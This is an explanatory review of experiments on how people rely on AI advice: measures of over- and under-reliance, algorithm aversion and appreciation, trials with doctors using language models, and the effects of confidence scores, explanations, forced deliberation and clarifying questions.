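| Best score at Ines's rate | 81 | About 77 |
| Ines's score | 75 | 75 |
| Reliance loss | 9 trees | About 7 trees |
| Discrimination loss | 6 trees | About 2 trees |

In both versions the rational surveyor follows the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements, so Ines under-relies. If only sharpness helps, most of her loss comes from under-relying, and telling her how accurate the AI is might be enough to correct this. Guo and colleagues also divide each loss by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline (10 or 4 trees, depending on the version), which makes experiments easier to compare.

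A discrimination loss of zero doesn't show that a person can tell good advice from bad. Tom always follows the AI, so he has no choice left about when to follow it. His discrimination loss is therefore zero even though he makes no attempt to discriminate, and his whole loss counts as reliance loss.

The scores can also reflect how serious each mistake is. If missing a diseased tree beside a road is worse than felling a healthy one, it can lose more points. If Ines and the AI were equally good at judging every tree, her expected score would be the same however much she relied on the AI, and there would be no reason to criticise her level of reliance.

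Guo and colleagues used the method to reanalyse three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from an American law school admission test with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this had reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have helped little.

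This result depends partly on how Guo and colleagues estimated the benchmark. When every case is different, nobody knows how often the AI is right about cases of that kind, so they treated each outcome as foreseeable, as in the first column of the table. That tends to overestimate the benchmark, and in the tree example it triples the discrimination loss. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a lower estimate, and report that their conclusions still held.

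The second experiment, on fake hotel reviews, was a poor test of teamwork because the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by considering their answers. In the third, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, and some had to make a prediction before they saw the AI's. Those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss than the others but a slightly higher discrimination loss. This supports Schemmer and colleagues' worry that asking for a first answer changes the behaviour they want to measure.

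The method covers only a choice between two answers, so it can't yet handle a surveyor who settles on a height between her own estimate and the AI's. A high discrimination loss also doesn't show whether people misjudged the AI or themselves, and the two errors may need different remedies.

### What participants need to know

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024), Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue that researchers are entitled to say people decided badly only if a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best decision from what the researchers told her. She must know her options, how the researchers will score her choice, and have some idea of how the information on her screen relates to the truth, for instance from a sample of past cases with their outcomes. Researchers should also judge decisions by the same rule they use to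 pay participants. The version published in 2025 is titled *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*.

On this standard, a good decision can turn out badly. Suppose a forecast gives a 30% chance of rain, and you lose 10 points for getting wet and 1 for carrying an umbrella. Leaving the umbrella at home loses you 3 points on average, so taking it is the right decision, even if the day stays dry. By the same reasoning, if all errors are equally bad, Ines should follow the AI for all 30 sharp photographs, although she will be wrong about three of them. Those three would count as over-reliance under Schemmer and colleagues' scheme, but on Hullman and colleagues' standard she made no mistake.

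Few experiments meet the standard. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of the 39 that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, only 10 had given participants enough information in at least one condition.

Schemmer and colleagues' experiment seems to fall short too. Participants knew they would earn 12 cents for each correct answer, but the researchers gave them no figure for the AI's accuracy and only two practice reviews with feedback. The system was generally 86% accurate, but it was right about only half of the reviews in the experiment because the researchers had selected as many errors as correct answers. We can't tell from the results whether people who rejected good advice showed poor judgement or made a reasonable guess about an unfamiliar system.

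But meeting the standard may make an experiment less like ordinary work. Many people use AI systems without being given a scoring rule or knowing how accurate the systems are on the task.

### Decisions without an answer key

Every method so far needs a known right answer. The test for warranted trust does too, since researchers have to know that they have made the system worse. Benk, who had recommended behavioural measures in 2024, later argued that many real decisions have no such answer. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in thick fog, with a thunderstorm on the way. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is in fact shorter. The hiker takes it, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The usual measures would record a success, because the advice was correct and the hiker followed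 it.

Benk and Sokol argue that trust calibration depends on three assumptions that often fail outside the laboratory. Suppose an AI tool compares two paths for a hiker in fog. The first assumption is that the right answer is known, but while anyone can measure which path is shorter, nobody can know beforehand which one the hiker will finish without an injury. The second is that the standard for judging the advice is stable, but an AI system may change what its users believe and want, and therefore the standard itself. The third is that the options are fixed, but the hiker could also wait for the fog to lift, turn back or ask someone with more experience.

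They use decision theorists' distinction between small worlds, in which all the possible states and consequences are known, and large worlds, in which some are unknown. Calibration suits small worlds. In large worlds, following an AI system means delegating, which is only one of several strategies for making a decision. People also follow rules and routines, or take small, reversible steps. A measure of whether the hiker relied on the tool correctly can't show whether delegating was a good strategy.

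The first assumption is clearly doubtful for some uses of chatbots. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer. If a woman asks whether to move back home to look after her father, researchers can record whether she takes the advice, but they have no correct answer against which to judge her reliance.

Benk and Sokol argue that calibration needs more than better mathematics such as Guo and colleagues'. They say this mathematics works only once someone has settled the options and the value of each outcome, which is the hard part in a large world. They welcome Hullman and colleagues' finding that most experiments leave the decision unclear, but reject the conclusion that studies without a fully defined decision can do little more than describe behaviour, because it would exclude the situations that interest them most.

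The reply refutes any claim that Guo and colleagues' method covers all decisions made with AI. It is less convincing against Hullman and colleagues, who set a condition only for researchers who want to say that people decided badly. Benk and Sokol also need a standard for saying so. They would judge the process by asking whether the decision was set up to reflect the person's goals and whether the strategy suited the decision. They admit this is difficult, since most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success, however sound the reasoning. So far they have proposed levels at which AI could help with a decision, but no way to score that help.

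The hiking story is also a weaker counterexample than it looks. The tool answered a question about distance, but the hiker presumably wanted to get down safely. If records showed that more people were hurt on the left path in storms, the recommendation would count as bad in a study that scored safe arrival. Scoring safe arrival corrects the wrong goal but doesn't supply the missing options, because a study can only score the choices its designers thought of.

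Many decisions that have no correct answer depend on smaller questions that do. A council deciding what to do about its ash trees must weigh the danger to traffic against shade and nesting birds, and its members may change their minds as they talk. But whether a particular tree is diseased has a correct answer, so the ratios and losses can measure how well Ines used the AI to find it. Even if she got all 100 trees right, a report that offered only felling or leaving each tree might keep the council from thinking of pruning or moving a footpath. Researchers could test for this by comparing the options that councils discuss with and without such a report.

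## Whether people rely on AI too much or too little

In experiments, people have relied on machines both too much and too little. In the 2010s, some psychologists reported that people avoid algorithms and others reported that people prefer them, while automation researchers kept finding people who made errors because they followed a machine. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers made different comparisons.

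Suppose Kofi, a second-hand piano dealer, values a piano at £6,000. If a colleague suggests £8,000, he raises his price to £6,600. If a pricing program suggests £8,000, he raises it to £6,900. Kofi gives the program more weight than his colleague, but that doesn't show whether he relies on it too much or too little. If its estimates are far better than his own, he still relies on it too little, and if it doesn't account for cracked soundboards, he may rely on it too much.

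### Algorithm aversion

Since the 1950s, researchers had found that simple statistical formulas usually predict better than human experts, yet people often preferred the human forecast. To find out why, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five studies with 2,367 participants, reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In one, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school and predicted how well real students had done there, using details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same details. Some participants first saw how well the model had predicted results for 15 students, some made 15 predictions of their own and saw how they had done, some did both, and some did neither. All of them then chose whether a bonus of up to $10 would depend on the model's next ten forecasts or their own.

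People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about the students, and 90% to 97% larger in another task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers. But participants who had seen the model's forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, chose it less often than participants who had not. In three of the four studies that tested this, the effect was significant even among people who had seen the model outperform the human forecaster.

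Participants seem to have judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the admissions study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own, larger errors did not reliably lower people's confidence in themselves. Pride can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared when people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's.

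Participants in the algorithm aversion paper who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation*. Some later authors still cite the paper as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms, which the term "algorithm aversion" suggests. The aversion also weakens if people keep some control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey report that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

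### Algorithm appreciation

Logg and colleagues tested whether people discount advice from algorithms in particular or advice in general. They gave all participants the same advice, but labelled it as coming from an algorithm for some and from people for others. Both labels were true because the advice was an average of many people's estimates. The table shows how far participants moved from their first answer towards the advice.

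| Task | Participants | Weight on "algorithm" | Weight on "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 45% | 30% |
| Forecast songs' places in the charts | 215 | 37% | 21% |
| Predict whether one person will be attracted to another | 286 | 38% | 26% |

In another experiment, 39 of 52 people who could choose their adviser picked the algorithm over another participant. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly predicted that people would give the algorithm less weight.

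The preference for the algorithm was weaker when people chose between it and their own estimate. National security professionals who make forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy.

Despite its name, algorithm appreciation is not overreliance. Someone who gets advice from one randomly chosen person should generally give it the same weight as their own estimate, 50%, and an average of hundreds of estimates presumably deserves more. In the photograph task, the advice was 163 pounds and the correct answer was 164. Participants who gave the advice a weight of 45% preferred the algorithm but still relied on it too little, as Kofi may do with his program.

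The same person can therefore show both aversion and appreciation. People tend to favour an algorithm over another person when they know little about either, and to turn away from it once they have seen it err or when the alternative is their own judgement. They may also rely on algorithms less in matters of their own taste. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people relied on friends rather than recommender systems for books, films and jokes. Their own participants did follow algorithms' advice about attraction, but they were predicting someone else's taste.

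### Following a machine into error

Evidence of over-reliance is just as old. In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues staged a fire evacuation in which a robot pointed the way out. Participants followed it, including people who had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. Some may have assumed that no experimenter would let a robot lead them into danger, so the result may partly reflect trust in the experimenters.

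Automation bias is the tendency to adopt automated advice without checking it. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they explained the bias by how people divide their attention, and found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot else to think about. On this view, an operator can follow bad advice because she is busy, even if she doesn't trust the machine much. Dratsch and colleagues later found automation bias among radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists, including experienced ones, did worse when an AI system suggested the wrong category.

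The measured rate of the bias depends on which assessments researchers include in the denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), they dropped a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. But in most of the 560 they could not have made this mistake, because the AI was right or they had already been wrong. The rate may therefore be low only because they had few chances to make the mistake. Time pressure did not change the rate, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

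### Doctors with language models

Three randomised trials summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026) could be read as showing that doctors rely on AI too little. In 2024 Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In their 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer, and did not automatically do better than GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial found that AI improved diagnosis whether doctors consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but doctors using AI had no clear advantage over the AI alone.

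Guo and colleagues' reanalyses showed that we can't tell from such results whether people are ignoring good advice or accepting bad advice. Bad advice does harm accuracy. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, also cited in *AI Consilium*, clinicians were less accurate when they were given systematically biased AI recommendations.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded what doctors thought before they saw the AI's advice. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each one, they saw the answer and cited sources from CORA, an assistant built on the language model Llama 4 Scout, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

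According to the published counts, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%). The doctors would have scored about five percentage points higher by accepting all of its advice, so they lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than they gained by rejecting wrong advice.

| Who was right at first | Cases | Doctors ended up right | Doctors ended up wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only CORA | 171 | 110 | 61 |
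| Only the doctor | 48 | 31 | 17 |

Doctors failed to take correct advice from CORA 36% of the time and gave in to incorrect advice 35% of the time. But because CORA was usually right when they disagreed, underreliance left them with 61 wrong answers and overreliance with 17. *Stuck on Suggestions* would count those 17 as 2% of all decisions, but they are 35% of the decisions in which doctors could have made that mistake.

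Chanda and colleagues stress false reliance in their title because doctors who had been right often switched to CORA's wrong answer when they thought its sources supported it. Doctors who thought at least one cited source supported CORA's answer kept their own in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. These numbers are small, and the doctors themselves judged the sources. Although Chanda and colleagues told them to rate support separately from correctness, a doctor who had begun to agree with CORA may have read its sources more generously, so her rating may have been a result of her change of mind rather than its cause.

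### Advisers that are always wrong

CORA deserved a good deal of trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people notice when an adviser deserves none. In four preregistered experiments, participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. One question was about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, and asked when it would be half as big as on day 10. (The answer is day 9.)

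The adviser was usually a language model, first GPT-4.5 and later GPT-5, told to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was true. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer on all of the first four questions, on two of them or on none. Jones and colleagues chose these four from the questions each participant had answered most confidently, half of them correctly and half incorrectly. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's first answer, and the table shows how many people then switched to the adviser's answer.

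| Decision-makers | Confidence before advice | Told the right answers? | Adviser right on all four | Right on two | Right on none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: 123 students | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: 128 students | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: 106 students | 95% | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3: 97 students | 95% | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
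| Experiment 4: 140 adults, GPT-5 as adviser | 90% | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| Experiment 4: 123 adults, human adviser | 90% | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

Students who learned the right answer after each conversation relied more on an adviser with a good record. Students who did not learn it were about as easy to persuade whether the adviser had been wrong four times or right four times (the gap between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant). Experiment 3 is the best test because Jones and colleagues randomly chose which students received feedback, whereas they ran the first two experiments at different times.

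The fifth question in Experiment 3 was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser was always wrong about it. So although the 67% and 21% look like good calibration, two thirds of the students with a previously reliable adviser gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of. That may have been reasonable, because the adviser had just corrected them on two questions they had also felt sure about, and by Hullman and colleagues' standard a reasonable decision can turn out badly. Still, the feedback that protected students from an unreliable adviser did not protect them from a reliable adviser's rare error.

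The 61% switching rate in Experiment 1 is harder to defend. Those students had seen the adviser be wrong four times in a row and rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet most of them accepted its next answer. Their low confidence in their own answers probably explains much of this. Someone who is nearly guessing loses little by switching, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. But a student who had fully learned from the adviser's record would have done the opposite of what it said.

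Without feedback, people noticed some falsehoods. In Experiment 3, they adopted the model's answer in 81% of the earlier disagreements when it was true and 48% when it was false. But after resisting one falsehood, they were no warier of the adviser on the next question. Some false answers were also hard to defend. When GPT-4.5 had to argue that the sourdough would reach half its size on day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations, compared with 4% of all conversations with a language model. Across the experiments, true answers were clearly more persuasive than false ones only for people who were already confident. The difference was about 17 points at 90% confidence but almost disappeared at 50%, which is a problem for people who consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer.

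In Experiment 4, across all five questions, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. Because the advice itself differed, this gap isn't necessarily algorithm appreciation, which Logg and colleagues tested by giving people the same advice under different labels. The human advisers were other participants, recruited online, who had to defend an assigned answer, and 48% of the time it was not the one they had chosen themselves. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as theirs. Even when defending a true answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. The comparison shows that GPT-5 argues better than an unprepared stranger, but not whether people would prefer it to a knowledgeable friend.

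The results have other limits. Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for correct answers, so participants may not have tried very hard. The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university, and everyone had only five short conversations in a single session. The questions were difficult, and students in a preliminary test got 47% right, no better than guessing. The models' answers were also meant to persuade, whereas an ordinary assistant's mistakes are mostly unintended and may be easier or harder to spot. Participants received immediate and certain feedback, but people who take a chatbot's career advice may wait years to see how it turns out, and even then be unable to tell whether the advice was responsible.

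Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people rely on a system less after seeing it fail, but their participants lost too much confidence, since the model was still the better forecaster. One possible explanation for the difference is that their model gave only numbers, while GPT-4.5 could make a new argument each time. Experiment 3 offers some support for this. After feedback had shown the adviser to be wrong four times, 6% of students followed it when it only stated an answer, compared with 21% when they had a conversation with it.

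### What people say about everyday use

Large surveys suggest that many people rely on AI more than their stated trust would predict. Almost half of the people in a global survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG said they would trust AI overall, according to Everett and colleagues. Ryser and colleagues report from the same research that 66% of employees rely on language models' output without checking it, and that over half said they had made mistakes at work by relying on it too much. They also cite the consulting firm EY's 2025 AI Sentiment Index, in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked what AI produced (27% in Germany).

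People can leave an AI's output unchecked without relying on it too much. Someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday rhyme has nothing to verify, and someone who asks it to shorten her own paragraph can see at once whether it has done so. The mistakes people admit to are better evidence of overreliance, but people can report only the mistakes they have noticed. They are even less likely to notice when they have ignored good advice, so surveys of this kind will tend to miss underreliance.

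Interviews with eight graduate students in computer science suggest why trust and use diverge (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026, *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*). The students trusted teaching assistants but avoided asking them for help because they were afraid of looking incompetent. They doubted the AI but used it constantly because it was available at two in the morning and wouldn't judge them. One reported using it "way more than I probably should". Eight students can't show how common this is, but if people rely on AI for convenience and to avoid embarrassment, lowering their trust in it may not make them use it less.

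### Which mistake to expect

People are most likely to rely too little on AI when they have seen a good system make mistakes, when they are experts, or when accepting the advice means giving up a judgement of their own. They are most likely to rely on it too much when they are unsure of the answer, too busy to check, and unlikely to find out later whether the advice was right. A fluent argument or a source that appears to support the advice increases overreliance. Many people who ask a chatbot a question are therefore at risk of relying on it too much, while an experienced professional who gets unrequested advice from a system at work is more likely to rely on it too little.

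Whether people lose more by overrelying or underrelying also depends on the system's accuracy, even if their habits stay the same. The dermatology doctors rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate as they accepted incorrect advice, and lost more by underrelying only because CORA was usually right when they disagreed. If the numbers had been reversed, with only CORA right in 48 cases and only the doctor right in 171, doctors with the same error rates would have rejected about 17 correct answers and accepted about 61 incorrect ones. As systems improve, underreliance should therefore account for more of the total loss. Wrong advice will become rarer, but each instance may be harder to catch because people will have less reason to expect it.

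Most of this evidence comes from exercises in which nobody could be harmed, and in several of them the researchers planted the errors. Field studies would need to record what the person thought before each decision, what the AI advised, what the person did, and how it turned out. Workplaces seldom record a first opinion, and outcomes can take months to emerge. AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as give advice, leave a more detailed record, since a company can log how often users approve an action or stop the agent midway. But if users approve more actions as they gain experience, they may have learned which ones are safe, or they may have stopped paying attention. To find out, someone would have to audit a random sample of approved actions and compare the error rates for new and experienced users.

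## Whether explanations, confidence scores and prompts to think improve reliance

People often follow wrong advice from an AI system because they can't tell it is wrong. Designers have tried to help people accept good advice and reject bad advice by showing how confident the system is, explaining its answers, or making people think before accepting them. In most experiments, these methods have done more to change how often people follow the AI than to improve their choice of which advice to follow.

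Suppose Leila decides claims for a travel insurer, and an AI system recommends paying or refusing each one. Each remedy assumes a different reason why she accepts bad recommendations:

- A confidence score assumes that she can't tell which recommendations are doubtful. If she learns that the system is only 60% sure, she can read the whole file.
- An explanation assumes that she can recognise bad reasoning when she sees it. If the system refuses a claim for a missed flight because of a clause about lost luggage, she should notice the mistake.
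- A prompt to think assumes that she knows enough to catch the mistake but finds it easier to accept the recommendation. If she has to decide before she sees it, she will notice when they disagree.

### Relying less and relying better

Say the system is right about 80 of 100 claims, and Leila follows 90% of its recommendations whether they are right or wrong. A general warning that AI makes mistakes might lower that rate to 70%. A better remedy would help her catch wrong recommendations without making her doubt the right ones.

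| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Claims decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| General warning | 56 | 14 | 62 |
| Remedy that exposes errors | 72 | 8 | 84 |

Leila can only pay or refuse, so she decides correctly whenever she rejects a wrong recommendation. The warning reduces her overreliance from 18 claims to 14, which would look like a success in a study that measured nothing else, but she now gets 12 more claims wrong. Her case illustrates the distinction Guo and colleagues drew between following an AI at the wrong rate and following it in the wrong cases. A remedy that changes only the rate can help only people who were following the AI too often or too rarely.

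### Confidence scores

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants practised on 20 cases. For each of 40 more, they made a prediction, then chose whether to keep it or use the AI's. Some also saw a confidence score, such as a message that the model was right 8 times out of 10 on similar people.

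Without the score, participants chose the AI's prediction about equally often at all confidence levels. With it, they chose the prediction more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%. The score had its intended effect on reliance, but participants' final predictions were no more accurate. When the model's confidence was high, they mostly agreed with it already, so relying on it more could do little to improve their accuracy. When its confidence was low, they were no better at the task than the model was. Leila could likewise use a score to choose which claims to examine, but it wouldn't improve her ability to examine them.

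Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by hiding marital status, the most informative attribute, from the model. This made no significant difference to how much they trusted the model, perhaps because it was almost as accurate without that attribute (83% instead of 84%). The experiment is therefore weak evidence about experts who have important information that a system lacks.

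The confidence score also has to be accurate. Zhang and colleagues checked that theirs was, but many machine-learning models produce scores that are higher than their accuracy justifies.

Language models can express doubt in words as well as numbers. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Such wording can only help if it appears on answers that are likely to be wrong. Adding more signs of doubt may not help, as Ojewale and colleagues suggest in the title of their 2026 study of visual uncertainty cues in language models' advice, *More is not better*.

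### Explanations that persuade

Early studies of explanations looked encouraging because people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice than when they worked alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI that was right 87% of the time. Anything that makes people follow such an AI more often will raise their scores, even an explanation with no useful information.

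Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases where the AI was about as accurate as people. In their studies, 1,626 participants either judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or answered questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had AI advice saw a recommendation and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer to a test question.

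On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's advice and confidence score reached 89%, better than either alone, but those who also saw an explanation did no better (88%). The pattern was similar for the other two tasks. Every group that saw the advice also saw a confidence score, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the score.

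Bansal and colleagues' summary says that explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether or not it was right, but their results for wrong advice are more mixed. When the AI was wrong, explaining its recommendation lowered people's accuracy on beer reviews and law school questions but raised it by 5% on book reviews. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes about books without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious mistakes led people to rely on the AI less.

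Participants often liked explanations that did not help them. On the beer reviews, 70% found the AI's assistance useful when it came with explanations written by a human expert, compared with 57% of those who saw only the recommendation and confidence score. The expert's explanations did not significantly improve participants' accuracy. A company that chose explanations based on users' preferences could easily choose ones that don't help them.

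One theory is that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Even if this is true, it may not make them more confident in their own decisions. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports no evidence that advice with an explanation raised people's confidence more than advice alone.

Explanations from language models can persuade people in the same way. In a 2025 experiment with 308 participants, Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Links to sources and contradictions within an explanation gave people something to check, and both reduced reliance on the incorrect answers.

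### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Perhaps explanations fail when checking them takes as much work as doing the task. If Leila has to read three pages of reasoning to check a recommendation about a three-page file, she may as well read the file instead, or accept the recommendation without reading either. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a right answer. Overreliance should therefore fall when an explanation makes checking much easier, or when a mistake has worse consequences.

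Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with mazes that each had four possible exits. An AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an exit, and in some conditions it also highlighted the path it had taken. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall. In the first study, 340 people worked on small, medium or large mazes. The highlighted path reduced overreliance on the large mazes, which are slow to solve by hand, but made no difference on the small ones. The researchers had also predicted a benefit on the medium mazes but did not find one.

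In the later studies, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check. A highlighted path, for example, is easier to check than a list of directions such as "left, up, right". Overreliance also fell when people earned more for a right answer. In the last study, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

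These results are good evidence that overreliance is partly a choice about effort, and that explanations can reduce it. But the mazes were unusually well suited to explanations, because every wrong answer had a visible flaw. A travel insurer's AI might cite the correct clause and summarise it fluently but get the date of the flight wrong. Leila would have to open the file to discover the error, because the explanation wouldn't reveal it. Explanations should work best when a solution is hard to find but easy to verify, as with a route or a calculation with its steps shown.

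When language models cite sources, their answers are easier to check, but people still have to read the sources and judge whether they support the answer. Chanda and colleagues found that dermatology doctors often gave up a correct answer when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong one. Pal and colleagues interviewed graduate students, who said that citations would overcome their reluctance to trust AI over human experts. Citations could increase overreliance if people trust an answer more because it cites sources but don't open them.

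### Making people think first

Doctors have long used checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt snap judgements. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on people receiving AI advice. In an online experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested substitutes.

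Some participants saw the advice and explanation at once, with or without a note about the AI's confidence. The others had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button if they wanted it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | When the AI was wrong | Over all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Advice and explanation at once | 8% | 56% |
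| Forced to think first | 27% | 57% |

Forcing people to think made them much better at catching the AI's mistakes, although they still did far worse on those questions than people who had no AI. They also followed its wrong choice of ingredient less often (48% of the time instead of 64%). But overall they did no better than people who saw the advice at once. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that when it was right, they picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for the people who saw the advice at once, which offset most of their gain on wrong advice.

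This trade-off may still be worthwhile if some mistakes matter more than others. If an insurer thought refusing a valid claim was much worse than paying an invalid one, it could require staff to think a claim through only when the AI recommended refusal.

The benefit also depended on the person. Buçinca and colleagues measured participants' need for cognition, or how much they enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing people to think helped both the high and low groups find the right ingredient, but only the high group became significantly better at choosing the whole replacement. If this holds at work, people already inclined to think will benefit most from a forced pause.

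Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways to improve how people rely on language models in an experiment with 400 participants. Participants answered law school logic questions or estimated quantities in images, first alone and then with a model's advice. One group saw a disclaimer about relying on the model, another saw its uncertain passages highlighted, and a third saw its reasoning without a direct answer. These interventions reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. The general warning in Leila's case had the same result. In some conditions, people became more confident after making the wrong choice about whether to rely on the model.

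### The cost in time and effort

A 30-second wait is tolerable in an experiment with 26 questions, but if Leila decides 200 claims a day, it would take 100 minutes of her time. She might use the waits to read the files, but she might equally look at her phone, in which case they wouldn't prompt her to think.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that did most to reduce overreliance. This trade-off is real but smaller than that summary suggests. People rated the systems that forced them to think as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but they did not find the task harder, and the differences in trust and preference were not statistically significant. The stronger evidence for the trade-off is that participants who trusted or liked a system more did worse when it was wrong.

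An insurer could save time by interrupting Leila only when the system's confidence is low. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews where its confidence was lower, so pausing only on those would have covered nearly all the mistakes in half the time. Bansal and colleagues tried something similar by highlighting evidence for the opposite answer when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with its low-confidence recommendations less often, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. As in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, people needed to find the right answer themselves as well as know when to doubt the AI.

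### Warnings and questions before the answer

Designers can also act before the advice appears, for instance by telling people what a system does badly. In the skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues, the warning that small changes to an image could alter the AI's score had only a modest effect. Compared with giving people little information, it significantly changed how well their trust was calibrated in three of six analyses, each using a different measure of the AI's performance. On average, the introductions explained about 3% of the variation in how well people's trust in individual cases was calibrated, while the set of cases they saw explained about 31%.

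Language models increasingly ask clarifying questions before they answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that users read the answer less carefully after such questions, even though the questions make them think about what they want. In the experiment, 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Each person received one answer that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one. In one case, the assistant chose a smart lock that the user could install herself, as she wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive when she needed it within one.

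| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, but they did not report more trust in the assistant. They pointed out 23% of the faults in parts of the answer that the questions had covered, compared with 37% of the faults in other parts.

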